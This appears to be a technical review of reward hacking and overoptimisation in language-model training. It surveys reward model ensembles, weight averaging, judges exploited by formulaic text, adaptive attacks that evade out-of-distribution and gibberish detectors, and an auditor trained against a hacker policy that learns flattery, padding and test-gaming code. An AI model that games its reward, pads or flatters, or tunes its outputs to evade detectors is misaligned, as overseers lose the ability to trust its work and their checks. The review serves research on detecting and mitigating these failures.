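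A direct test on gibberish would be easier than Gleave and Irving's because it wouldn't need an oracle. Any meaningless string that scores above a good answer is a known error. One of *RewardUQ*'s starting points, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is also one of the two models that TOMPA attacked, so researchers could compute its error bars for TOMPA's strings and for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. No published study seems to have done this. An AUROC near 1 would show that the error bars separate good answers from gibberish found by a search that didn't use the error bars. A search that also penalized large error bars might find different strings.

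## Reward model ensembles under optimisation

Gleave and Irving found that an ensemble's disagreement is only weakly related to its errors on ordinary text, but an ensemble could still help in training. Training pushes a policy towards responses that score too high. If several reward models make their worst errors on different responses, one model's error need not raise the combined score much. Some developers therefore train several reward models and optimise the policy against a combination of their scores. This helps only with errors that the models don't share.

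### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of $k$ reward models. They used the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

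Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The table shows the three rules applied to made-up scores, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6, 5, 6, 7, 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Gibberish that one model overrates | 30, 1, 2, 0, 2 | 7 | 0 | −59.4 |
| Gibberish that all five overrate | 30, 31, 29, 30, 30 | 30 | 29 | 29.8 |

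Under the mean, one model's error can rank the gibberish in the second row above the good answer. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one model scores the gibberish correctly, but it also lets one unfairly low score pull down a good answer. All three rules fail when all five models make the same mistake.

### Large gains in a controlled setup

Coste and colleagues rebuilt Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation experiment with open models. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models of the same size, either 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. All five learned from the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the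 starting weights of the final layer.

They first tried best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than those of single models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Taking the minimum score or penalising variance led to no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

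Those percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single model's choice about 58% of the time. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the mean won 72% of the time and the variance penalty 74%.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score, and this held when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, stopping it took a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy clearly worse.

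A developer who weakens the KL penalty relies more on the ensemble to give gibberish low scores. The earlier example, a 64-token fragment written 32 times, had a KL term of about 739 nats. A coefficient of 0.2 takes 148 points off its reward, while 0.01 takes off only 7.4. If all five models overrated that text, a developer who had chosen the lower coefficient would have given up most of the protection against it.

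With noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% when the objective penalised variance. The gold score is better evidence that the method worked, because the policy was directly rewarded for keeping the variance low.

The printed answers show some of what the gold score measured. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The ensemble policies repeated themselves less, although one explained cloud computing by repeating several times that users can access data quickly and easily. Their answers also gave distances to Seattle-Tacoma airport ranging from 10.7 to 70 miles. The ensembles seem to have made the text more readable without making it accurate.

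Another reason to use ensembles is that a developer can't reliably pick the most robust reward model in advance. Some of the five models were much easier to over-optimise than others, and their loss on held-out data didn't predict which. In one case, the model with the highest loss was not over-optimised, while models with lower losses were.

Ensembles that need less compute may also work. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used three separate output layers on a shared network instead of three full reward models. It reports that this prevented the fall in gold reward that occurred with a single 1.3-billion-parameter proxy over 15 passes through the data.

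### Different pretraining, and mistakes that survived it

Coste and colleagues' five proxies all came from one pretrained model. The gold model also supplied both the labels and the final evaluation, so any mistake it shared with the proxies could not show up in the results. Eisenstein and colleagues changed both parts of the design.

The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Each of the five used a different random seed, which set its starting weights and the sample of web text it saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helping a user in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that the article supports. The reward models for the first two tasks were trained on human preferences,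 and those for the third on examples labelled by whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models performed about equally well on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries, for instance, averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But for both Reddit summaries and dialogue, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate each other's choices. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members built from one pretrained model are too alike.

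Ensembles also performed better when their members had different pretraining. The researchers used the 3-billion-parameter models to choose summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-n, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the starting policy's.

| Reward used to choose summaries | Win rate | Share of losses removed |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% | – |
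| Mean of five that differ only in fine-tuning | 87.3% | 14% |
| Mean of five that differ in pretraining | 90.0% | 32% |

The choice of combination rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum generally did worse than the others. By contrast, Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels had favoured the more cautious rules.

Under reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single models and least common with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. For those ensembles, the larger reward model's score fell only when the members were the smallest size. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the members, and evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, showed more over-optimisation. A gold model can therefore miss damage when it shares training data with the proxies,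 and the same caution applies to Coste and colleagues' gold scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific habits that the policies had picked up. They found five, and training on the mean of five differently pretrained models did not prevent any of them:

| Task | What changed during training on the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | List-style answers rose to roughly 50%, from about 8% in the preference data |
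| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | The amount of text copied in sequence from the post doubled |
| News summaries | Summaries became much shorter |
| News summaries | Fewer summaries contained numbers |

For Reddit summaries, the policy exaggerated people's real preference for slightly longer ones. The lists are harder to explain, because they were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones.

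The lists are also weaker evidence of a shared mistake than the other cases. When the researchers trained a separate policy on each of the five reward models, only three of the policies reached the 50% level. Taking the minimum score might therefore have discouraged lists, but the published curves cover only the mean. Summary length is a clearer case because summaries grew substantially longer under every reward model.

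### Why the models go wrong together

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to where ensembles tend to disagree. Near the boundary between good and bad answers, small differences in training make the models disagree. Far from the training data, where optimisation moves the policy's output, all the models may extend the same learned trend, so they agree even though none was trained on similar answers.

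Take the earlier example of a reward model that adds 0.01 points per word, and suppose that five models add 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 points. If each model keeps adding points at its own rate, a 2,000-word answer gains between 12.8 and 19.2 points over a 400-word one:

| Combination rule | Gain from 1,600 extra words |
|---|---|
| Mean | 16.0 |
| Minimum | 12.8 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 13.4 |

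The models all add points for extra length, but they disagree about how many. The variance grows with the square of the extra length, so the penalty eventually outweighs the added points. In this example, that happens after 5,000 extra words, when the answer is 5,400 words long.

Ensembles should do better against errors from weights that training never corrected than against errors from learned patterns. An uncorrected weight can be positive in one reward model and negative in another, and taking the lowest score across the ensemble then rejects gibberish that only the first model overrates. Models built on the same pretrained network may still share some of these errors.

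### A crowd of judges that still collapsed

Using models from different developers did not prevent a collapse either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics without giving it the answers. A language model judge read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes".

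When the policy acted as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and some repeated the final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy and three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found templates that most of the judges accepted.

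This result is more telling because the policy found high-scoring text even though the reward was an average of logarithms, which a single low probability reduces much more than it would an average of probabilities. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth at 0.01, the average logarithm is −1.16. If all four put it at 0.5, the average is −0.69, so one firm "No" lowers the reward more than general doubt does.

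The judges were general language models answering a yes-or-no question, so the experiment doesn't directly test reward models trained on preferences. The collapsed text also wasn't random gibberish, although some of it had little content. But the policy exploited the judges together even though they came from several developers and had different pretraining.

### Scores alone can't reveal a shared error

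*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab, proves that this problem has no solution within the ensemble. The proof treats each model's score as the sum of three parts:

$$r_j(x,a)=q(x,a)+b_j(x)+e_j(x,a)$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of response $a$ to prompt $x$, $b_j$ is model $j$'s constant for that prompt, and $e_j$ is its error on that response. The errors average zero over the responses being compared. Now take any function $h(x,a)$ that also averages zero, add it to the quality and subtract it from every model's error:

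$$\big(q+h\big)+b_j+\big(e_j-h\big)=q+b_j+e_j=r_j$$

Every score stays the same, but the true quality and the shared error have both changed.

For example, suppose that five reward models all give response A a score of 4 and response B a score of 0, and that both responses are equally common. Two explanations fit these scores:

| | Quality of A | Shared error on A | Quality of B | Shared error on B |
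|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models are right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The models are wrong together | 0 | +4 | 4 | −4 |

In the first case the ensemble chooses the better response, and in the second, the worse one. Every statistic of the scores, including the mean, minimum and variance, is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the scores can distinguish them. Adding more models that make the same mistake doesn't help.

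The algebra is simple, but it applies to every combination rule. It does not rule out methods that use other information, such as the text itself, a known correct answer, or an assumption about which kinds of text are bad. For gibberish, it is safe to assume that random code fragments are not good answers.

### Agreement can rise as the ensemble gets worse

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how a shared error affects the two quantities that a developer would care about. Suppose $J$ models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between them. The variance of the ensemble's mean error and the expected disagreement between the models are

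$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The formula for disagreement assumes that the models have the same constant for each prompt, since different constants would inflate it.

For five models with $\sigma^2=1$ and no correlation, the variance of the mean is $0.2+0.8\times0=0.2$ and the expected disagreement is $0.8\times1=0.8$. At a correlation of 0.6, the variance is $0.2+0.8\times0.6=0.68$ and the disagreement is $0.8\times0.4=0.32$. The last column gives the number of independent models whose mean would be as accurate, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$.

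| Error correlation | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The two variances always add up to $\sigma^2$, so if the size of the individual errors stays fixed, any fall in disagreement comes with an equal rise in the error that remains after averaging. A developer who monitored only disagreement would think the ensemble was becoming more reliable as it got worse. Adding models reduces the remaining error only up to a point. If the correlation between errors is 0.6, averaging a hundred models would still leave a variance of $0.604\sigma^2$.

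As with a single reward model, the largest error a search can find grows with the standard deviation of the ensemble's errors. Raising the correlation between members' errors from 0 to 0.6 multiplies that standard deviation by about 1.8.

These formulas also help interpret Coste and colleagues' variance measurements. The small rise in variance under the variance penalty could mean that the policy kept producing outputs the models scored correctly, or that it moved to outputs they all misjudged in the same way. The gold score supports the first explanation, but it can't reveal mistakes that the gold model shares.

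### How independent real reward models are

Afrin and Shihab tested these ideas on five reward models (three DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral). They measured errors against a Llama-based reward model that was not in any ensemble. A four-model ensemble with members from all three families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models.

The larger ensemble still helped. When choosing among 32 responses, a single DeBERTa model overrated its choice by 1.19 for one response generator and 1.27 for another, while the ensemble overrated its choice by 0.80 and 0.69. The loss in quality from not choosing the best available response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The test included only one four-model combination, so part of the difference may come from which models were in it.

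A second test avoided that problem by trying all 31 combinations of the five models. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 mathematics problems, and each solution was checked against the exact answer. On the 120 problems held back for the final test, the full ensemble picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points).

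The combination rule again made little difference:

| Rule for choosing among 32 solutions | Chose a correct solution |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Minimum of five | 10.8% |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |

None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable. About 37% of the problems had a correct solution among the 32, so even the best rules usually failed to pick one when they could have. The solutions came from a very weak model that got only 3% of its attempts right, so the result may not extend to stronger policies.

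Both tests used best-of-n on ordinary model output. Neither involved training a policy against the ensemble, and such training could shift the policy toward responses on which the reward models' errors are more strongly correlated.

### Diversity against weight averaging

Making the models in an ensemble more different should reduce the errors they share. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this, since different pretraining helped more than different fine-tuning. But few developers can afford to pretrain several large models for one ensemble. Using existing models from different developers is cheaper, though the results from Rentschler and Roberts's judges and the low number of equivalent independent models suggest that a large part of the error would still be shared.

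Cost has also led researchers to merge reward models into one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different settings and data orders, and then averaged their weights:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than one reward model. In summarisation experiments, a policy trained on the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model, according to a model used as a proxy for human preference. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the reward from a separate control model and delayed the decline in that reward, but did not prevent it.

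Averaging the models' weights differs from averaging their scores because the models' lower layers differ. If only the last layer differed, the two methods would give the same result, because each score would be a weighted sum of the same features. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the lower layers keeps the features that all the runs learned and weakens those that individual runs picked up by memorising wrong labels. This should help with noisy data. By the same reasoning, averaging would also keep a preference for length if every run had learned it.

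Weight averaging also limits how diverse the models can be. It works only because shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models close enough to average, and models pretrained separately generally can't be merged this way. A developer therefore has to choose between a merged model, which takes less compute to run, and the more varied ensemble that Eisenstein and colleagues recommend. A merged model also returns only one score, so it provides no measure of disagreement between the models.

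A more recent method also merges weights, but creates the variety within one model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of a language model into eight "experts", with one always active and the others handling different inputs. They trained the experts on preferences and then merged them into one reward model. In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, two of the method's three versions generally had higher gold scores during training than weight averaging or ensembles of four reward models. Scoring with a four-model ensemble took about four times as long as scoring with the merged model.

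Gold scores under the merged model still fell after peaking. GPT-4.1 nano compared answers from a policy trained on the best merged version with answers from one trained on the mean of four models. It preferred the merged version's answers 22.0% of the time and the ensemble's 17.6%, and rated the rest as ties. Fu and Xue designed the method because ensembles and weight averaging can remain vulnerable when the individual reward models have similar biases.

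### Information from outside the ensemble

Scores can't reveal an error that all the ensemble members share, so a reliable remedy needs other evidence. Rentschler and Roberts supplied this evidence by adding the correct answer to some of the judge's prompts. Accuracy stayed stable during long training when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

Part of the reason 1% is enough may be that the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number. Suppose that an empty template raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 on 99 problems. The total gain is about 4.1. If the judge can see the correct answer on one further problem, and its probability of "Yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.01 there, the loss is about 4.6, more than the gain. These numbers are invented, but the training method did use the size of the rewards directly, without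 dividing by their standard deviation as ordinary GRPO does.

Most chatbot requests have no single correct answer, so developers need another kind of check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system in which a separate judge checks each response against a list of penalties for known forms of reward hacking. The list can grow, but a language model rejects any new penalty that overlaps with an existing one, so that the policy isn't penalised several times for the same behaviour. A penalty for meaningless text would be easy to write, but the check would still depend on a judge, and some judges accept gibberish.

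Checks from outside the ensemble also disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a substitute for checking against correct answers.

If a check has random errors of variance $\tau^2$, comparing every model with it also adds $\tau^2$ to the estimated variance of the models' shared error. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a check with $\tau^2=1$ gave an estimate of 1.626. Multiplying the errors measured against two independent checks and averaging the products gave an estimate of 0.623.

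The correction works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is hard to establish for two language models. It also needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used it to calculate a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error for mathematics problems, but with 80 pairs of responses the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

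### Ensembles and gibberish

No published study seems to have measured whether a policy trained against an ensemble writes gibberish. The closest evidence is that ensembles reduced repetitive text in Coste and colleagues' samples, while a crowd of judges did not prevent empty templates in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. Some of the text found with Bukharin and colleagues' Adv-RM contained gibberish, but the method looks for disagreement between reward models, so its successes don't show how often reward models overrate the same gibberish. Zhang and colleagues attacked one reward model at a time.

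The theory gives some reason to expect ensembles to do better against gibberish than against padding or lists, because more of the error on gibberish may be accidental. The protection would still be incomplete. Suppose five reward models share the same features, and training has left 400 of those features with weights of random sign in each model. By chance, all five models would have the same sign on about one feature in 16, or 25 of the 400. Random gibberish would rarely raise the score through those 25 features alone, so at least one model would usually score it low. But a search that maximised the lowest of the five scores would favour text that raised the score through those 25 features.

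## Detectors facing an optimiser that adapts to them

A search that raises the lowest of five scores is already a form of adaptive optimisation, because its objective includes getting past the safeguard as well as earning a high reward. The same can happen with any detector. If $D$ is the detector's score, with higher values for stranger text, and $\tau$ is the threshold above which it flags a response, the optimiser's problem is

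$$\max_y\ r(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x,y)\le\tau$$

Let $y^*$ be the best answer that the policy would otherwise write. The detector prevents gibberish only if every gibberish string either exceeds the threshold or gets less reward than $y^*$. It fails if the search can reach even one gibberish string that does neither.

### Turning the threshold into a penalty

Reinforcement learning optimises a single reward, so a developer would usually replace the threshold with a penalty and maximise $r(x,y)-\lambda D(x,y)$. Training then pushes the policy to lower the detector's score, either by writing better text or by writing gibberish that the detector scores too low. The numbers below are invented.

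| Response | Reward | Detector score | Total at $\lambda=1$ | Total at $\lambda=3$ | Total at $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 17 | 2 | 15 | 11 | −3 |
| Gibberish A | 44 | 9 | 35 | 17 | −46 |
| Gibberish B | 30 | 4 | 26 | 18 | −10 |
| Gibberish C | 15 | 1 | 14 | 12 | 5 |

No value of $\lambda$ puts the good answer first, because it beats string B only if $\lambda$ is above 6.5 and string C only if $\lambda$ is below 2. With a heavy penalty, the policy writes string C, which has a lower reward than the good answer but also a lower detector score. Rejecting every output with a detector score above 3 would work here, since only the good answer and string C would pass, and the good answer has the higher reward. With a threshold of 5, string B would also pass, and the policy would write it instead.

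Outright rejection also gives a search less information than a smooth penalty does. If the detector rejects all eight responses in a GRPO group and each gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A smooth penalty still ranks the eight by how close they came to passing, which makes it easier both to train with and to evade.

Uncertainty estimates have the same problem when they are used in training. Pan and colleagues give responses with wide uncertainty intervals less influence on the policy, so a bad response with a high score and a narrow interval keeps most of its influence.

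### Why a high AUROC is no guarantee

AUROC is an average over pairs of inputs, so it barely reflects the rare exceptions that an optimiser searches for. Suppose a detector rates one gibberish string in 10,000 as more ordinary than every good answer, and all other gibberish as stranger. Its AUROC is 0.9999. A test on 1,000 random strings would have a 90% chance of including none of the exceptions, in which case the measured AUROC would be 1. But there are more than $10^{10{,}000}$ possible strings of 2,048 tokens, so more than $10^{9{,}996}$ would pass the detector. Most of these would presumably have low rewards, but the test doesn't rule out high rewards for some of them.

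*Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) describes a density-based detector that tests whether a particular generator produced an image. The paper reports that an attacker who knew the fitted densities lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.9999 to 0.3105 by changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255. Attacks that didn't use the fitted densities left the AUROC above 0.995, even with changes twice as large. The paper leaves open what an attacker could do by repeatedly querying the score. A policy has that access when the detector is part of its reward, and TOMPA needed only the same kind of access to exploit the Skywork models.

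A text detector has a similar weakness. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) trained a small network to recognise transcripts in which an AI agent had gamed its task. On fixed data, the network's AUROC was 0.965, about as high as that of a leading language model used as a judge. But changing a single token could mislead the network, and it missed 23% of cases after they were reworded.

### What robust detectors for images achieve

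In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial images and evaded all of them by adding each detector to the attack's objective. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacks weren't designed to evade it, but none when they were. The attacks designed to evade it altered the images only about 10% more.

Newer detectors hold up better but still give weak protection. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested detectors on small photographs. The attack could change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels to make a strange image look ordinary. The energy score's AUROC fell to 3.24%, which means the altered images scored as more ordinary than real ordinary images in about 97% of comparisons.

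Their own method adds random noise to an image 25 times. It takes the median of the detector's scores and gives extra credit to images whose scores are both high and stable. The best version had an AUROC of 86.64% without an attack and 58.81% under the strongest one, not far above guessing. More noise makes the method harder to attack but worse at its job:

| Amount of noise | AUROC without attack | AUROC under strongest attack |
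|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

These attacks targeted the underlying detector, not the smoothed score that the method uses. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the smoothed score directly, with smaller changes to the image, but this attack was slightly weaker. A stronger attack on the smoothed score might exist.

Combining several detectors doesn't solve the problem either. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals: an energy score, how close an image is to a change of label, and how much the prediction varies when the image is flipped or cropped. Gursoy and Mansard then attacked the combination with full knowledge of it, trying to make a classifier mislabel an image while keeping the detector's score low. The weight on evading the detector is $\lambda$. The table gives the percentage of images that were both mislabelled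 and undetected, at a 5% false alarm rate, for four image classifiers.

| Classifier | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 |

At $\lambda=0$, the attack ignores the detector. Against Swin-T, it succeeded on 16.3% of images with this setting and 99.3% with a well-chosen weight. Too much weight on evasion ruined the attack, presumably because the images then kept their correct labels. Someone who tested only $\lambda=2$ would have concluded that the detector was fairly robust. Carlini and Wagner had warned that the most obvious attack objective often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

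The images that evaded the combination also evaded the energy score and four other standard detectors at least 99% of the time, although Gursoy and Mansard had not targeted those detectors separately. They conclude that their method is not robust to an attacker who takes it into account.

A fully adaptive attack on the detector in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) lowered its AUROC to between 55.4% and 67.1% on three datasets. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the most favourable figures, with AUROC falling by only 6.72% under an attack that could change pixels by up to 16 levels. However, the false alarm rate doubled, and a developer filtering training data would notice that more than the drop in AUROC.

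We can't apply these numbers to reward models. An image attack starts from a given picture, may change it only slightly, and usually follows the detector's gradients. A policy has far more freedom because it can write any string, but it has to search through discrete tokens. TOMPA suggests that this search is manageable, at least when the reward is the only target.

The smoothing idea might carry over to reward models. A developer could score a response several times with random tokens removed and distrust any score that varies widely. The strings from TOMPA's identity attack on the Llama-based model lost more than 20 points when Zhang and colleagues cut off the last 256 of 2,048 tokens, so some of them might fail this test. But the search that found them scored only complete responses. A search that used the smoothed score would favour strings that still score highly with tokens missing.

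### Gibberish classifiers as penalties

A more direct approach is to penalise text that a trained gibberish classifier flags. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) did this while training a policy to write test instructions for another language model. A public classifier estimated the probability that an instruction was gibberish, and training subtracted that probability from the reward, alongside a KL penalty. The classifier's documentation lists random letters, unconnected words and ungrammatical sentences as examples of gibberish.

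The policies quickly learned to keep the penalty low, and the paper concludes that most of their text was not gibberish. Its evidence is the classifier's own score, which training had pushed down. The score would also be low if the policies had found nonsense that the classifier didn't recognise.

Something similar happened in *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a later project that used a gibberish classifier as a penalty while training a language model to write test prompts for image generators. The classifier missed nonsense made of punctuation, so the researchers added a hand-written rule against it. The rule deals with punctuation, but they could write it only because they had seen the problem. Text like TOMPA's, with its repeated code fragments and scraps of several languages, might need another rule.

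The size of the penalty matters too. The classifier's probability that a response is gibberish can't exceed 1, so subtracting it unscaled could never cancel the 26.3 points by which TOMPA's gibberish beat GPT-5's answers. If a developer multiplied the probability by 100 and good answers got a probability of zero, gibberish would still score higher whenever its own probability was below 26.3%. Multiplying by 1,000 would lower that limit to 2.6%, but a good answer containing a table or some code could then lose 50 points if the classifier gave it a probability of 5%.

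Checking for abnormal scores can also fail, even when nobody is trying to evade the check. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered solutions to mathematics problems in ways that exploit process reward models, for example by adding steps. One of its defences treated a score as unreliable if it fell outside the range found on 1,000 honest solutions. This caught almost none of the altered solutions, because their scores were inflated but still within that range.

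### An auditor trained against a hacker

A developer can look for gaps in a fixed detector during training and teach the detector to close them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with two models that train against each other. A "hacker" policy searches for responses that exploit a fixed reward model, and an "auditor" learns to recognise them.

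The auditor is a network of 25 to 50 million parameters. It reads the reward model's internal state $h$ and returns a probability $A$ that the response is genuine. The hacker maximises

$$r(x,y)+\lambda_A\log A(h)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

so it gains by raising the reward, by looking genuine and by staying close to its starting model. At the chosen weight of 0.5, a response that the auditor rates 0.89 loses 0.06 points, one rated 0.21 loses 0.78, and one rated 0.01 loses 2.3.

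The auditor needs examples of both kinds. Genuine ones are preferred responses from the preference data, which the researchers checked with a separate measure for each task. Exploits are harder to label, because some of the hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. The method therefore gives each of them a suspicion score:

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

$G$ is the margin by which the hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. $C$ is the cosine between two directions in the reward model's internal space: from the rejected response to the hacker's, and from the rejected response to the preferred one. Suppose the preferred response scores 3, the rejected one 1 and the hacker's 7, so $G$ is $(7-3)/(3-1)=2$. If the two directions nearly match, with $C=0.9$, the suspicion is 0.2. If $C$ is 0.2, the suspicion is 1.6, and the response is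 a much better candidate for the exploit examples.

The two models take turns updating. For the first 200 steps, the auditor updates once for every five hacker updates. After that, it updates only while the hacker is succeeding, so that the hacker can catch up. A store of up to 1,000 earlier exploits that fooled the auditor keeps it from forgetting how to detect them.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the auditor and train a new policy on the reward multiplied by $A^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. With $\gamma=2$, a response rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%.

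They tested this on flattery (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), padded summaries, and code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training method | Flattery rate | Summary length (tokens) | Test-gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
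| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 206 | 36.1% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward gated by the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The gate did best on all three problems, with little loss of performance. Helpfulness in the flattery test was 78.6, compared with 79.2 for plain PPO, and the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. Two other 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

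The auditor also separated responses that the reward model could not. Its ratings averaged 0.89 for 500 genuine responses and 0.21 for 500 exploits with similarly high rewards. GPT-4, which saw only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The auditor's AUROC averaged 0.82 across the three tasks. The paper also gives error rates of 4% to 9% for high-scoring responses, which would imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, so the two figures must come from different test sets.

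### How hard the hacker pushed

The hacker adapted to the auditor throughout the first stage, which makes this a more demanding test than most. Beigi and colleagues froze the auditor for the second stage, so only the policy could adapt, because they expected ordinary training to put less pressure on the auditor than the hacker had. The auditor's rating was part of the policy's reward, so training did push the policy to evade the auditor, but separate measures of flattery and gaming show that it mostly failed.

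One of their experiments supports that expectation. When they trained the hacker on the gated reward used in the second stage, 44% of its attempts were verified exploits, compared with 71% under the original objective. But the lower rate also means the second stage is a fairly gentle test. They did not train a new hacker against the finished auditor.

They argue that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, whereas the auditor keeps checking throughout training. But a frozen auditor is as fixed as a retrained reward model, and a policy trained for longer might get around it too. Updating the auditor alongside the policy, as Su and colleagues did with their video reward model, would address this but could make training less stable.

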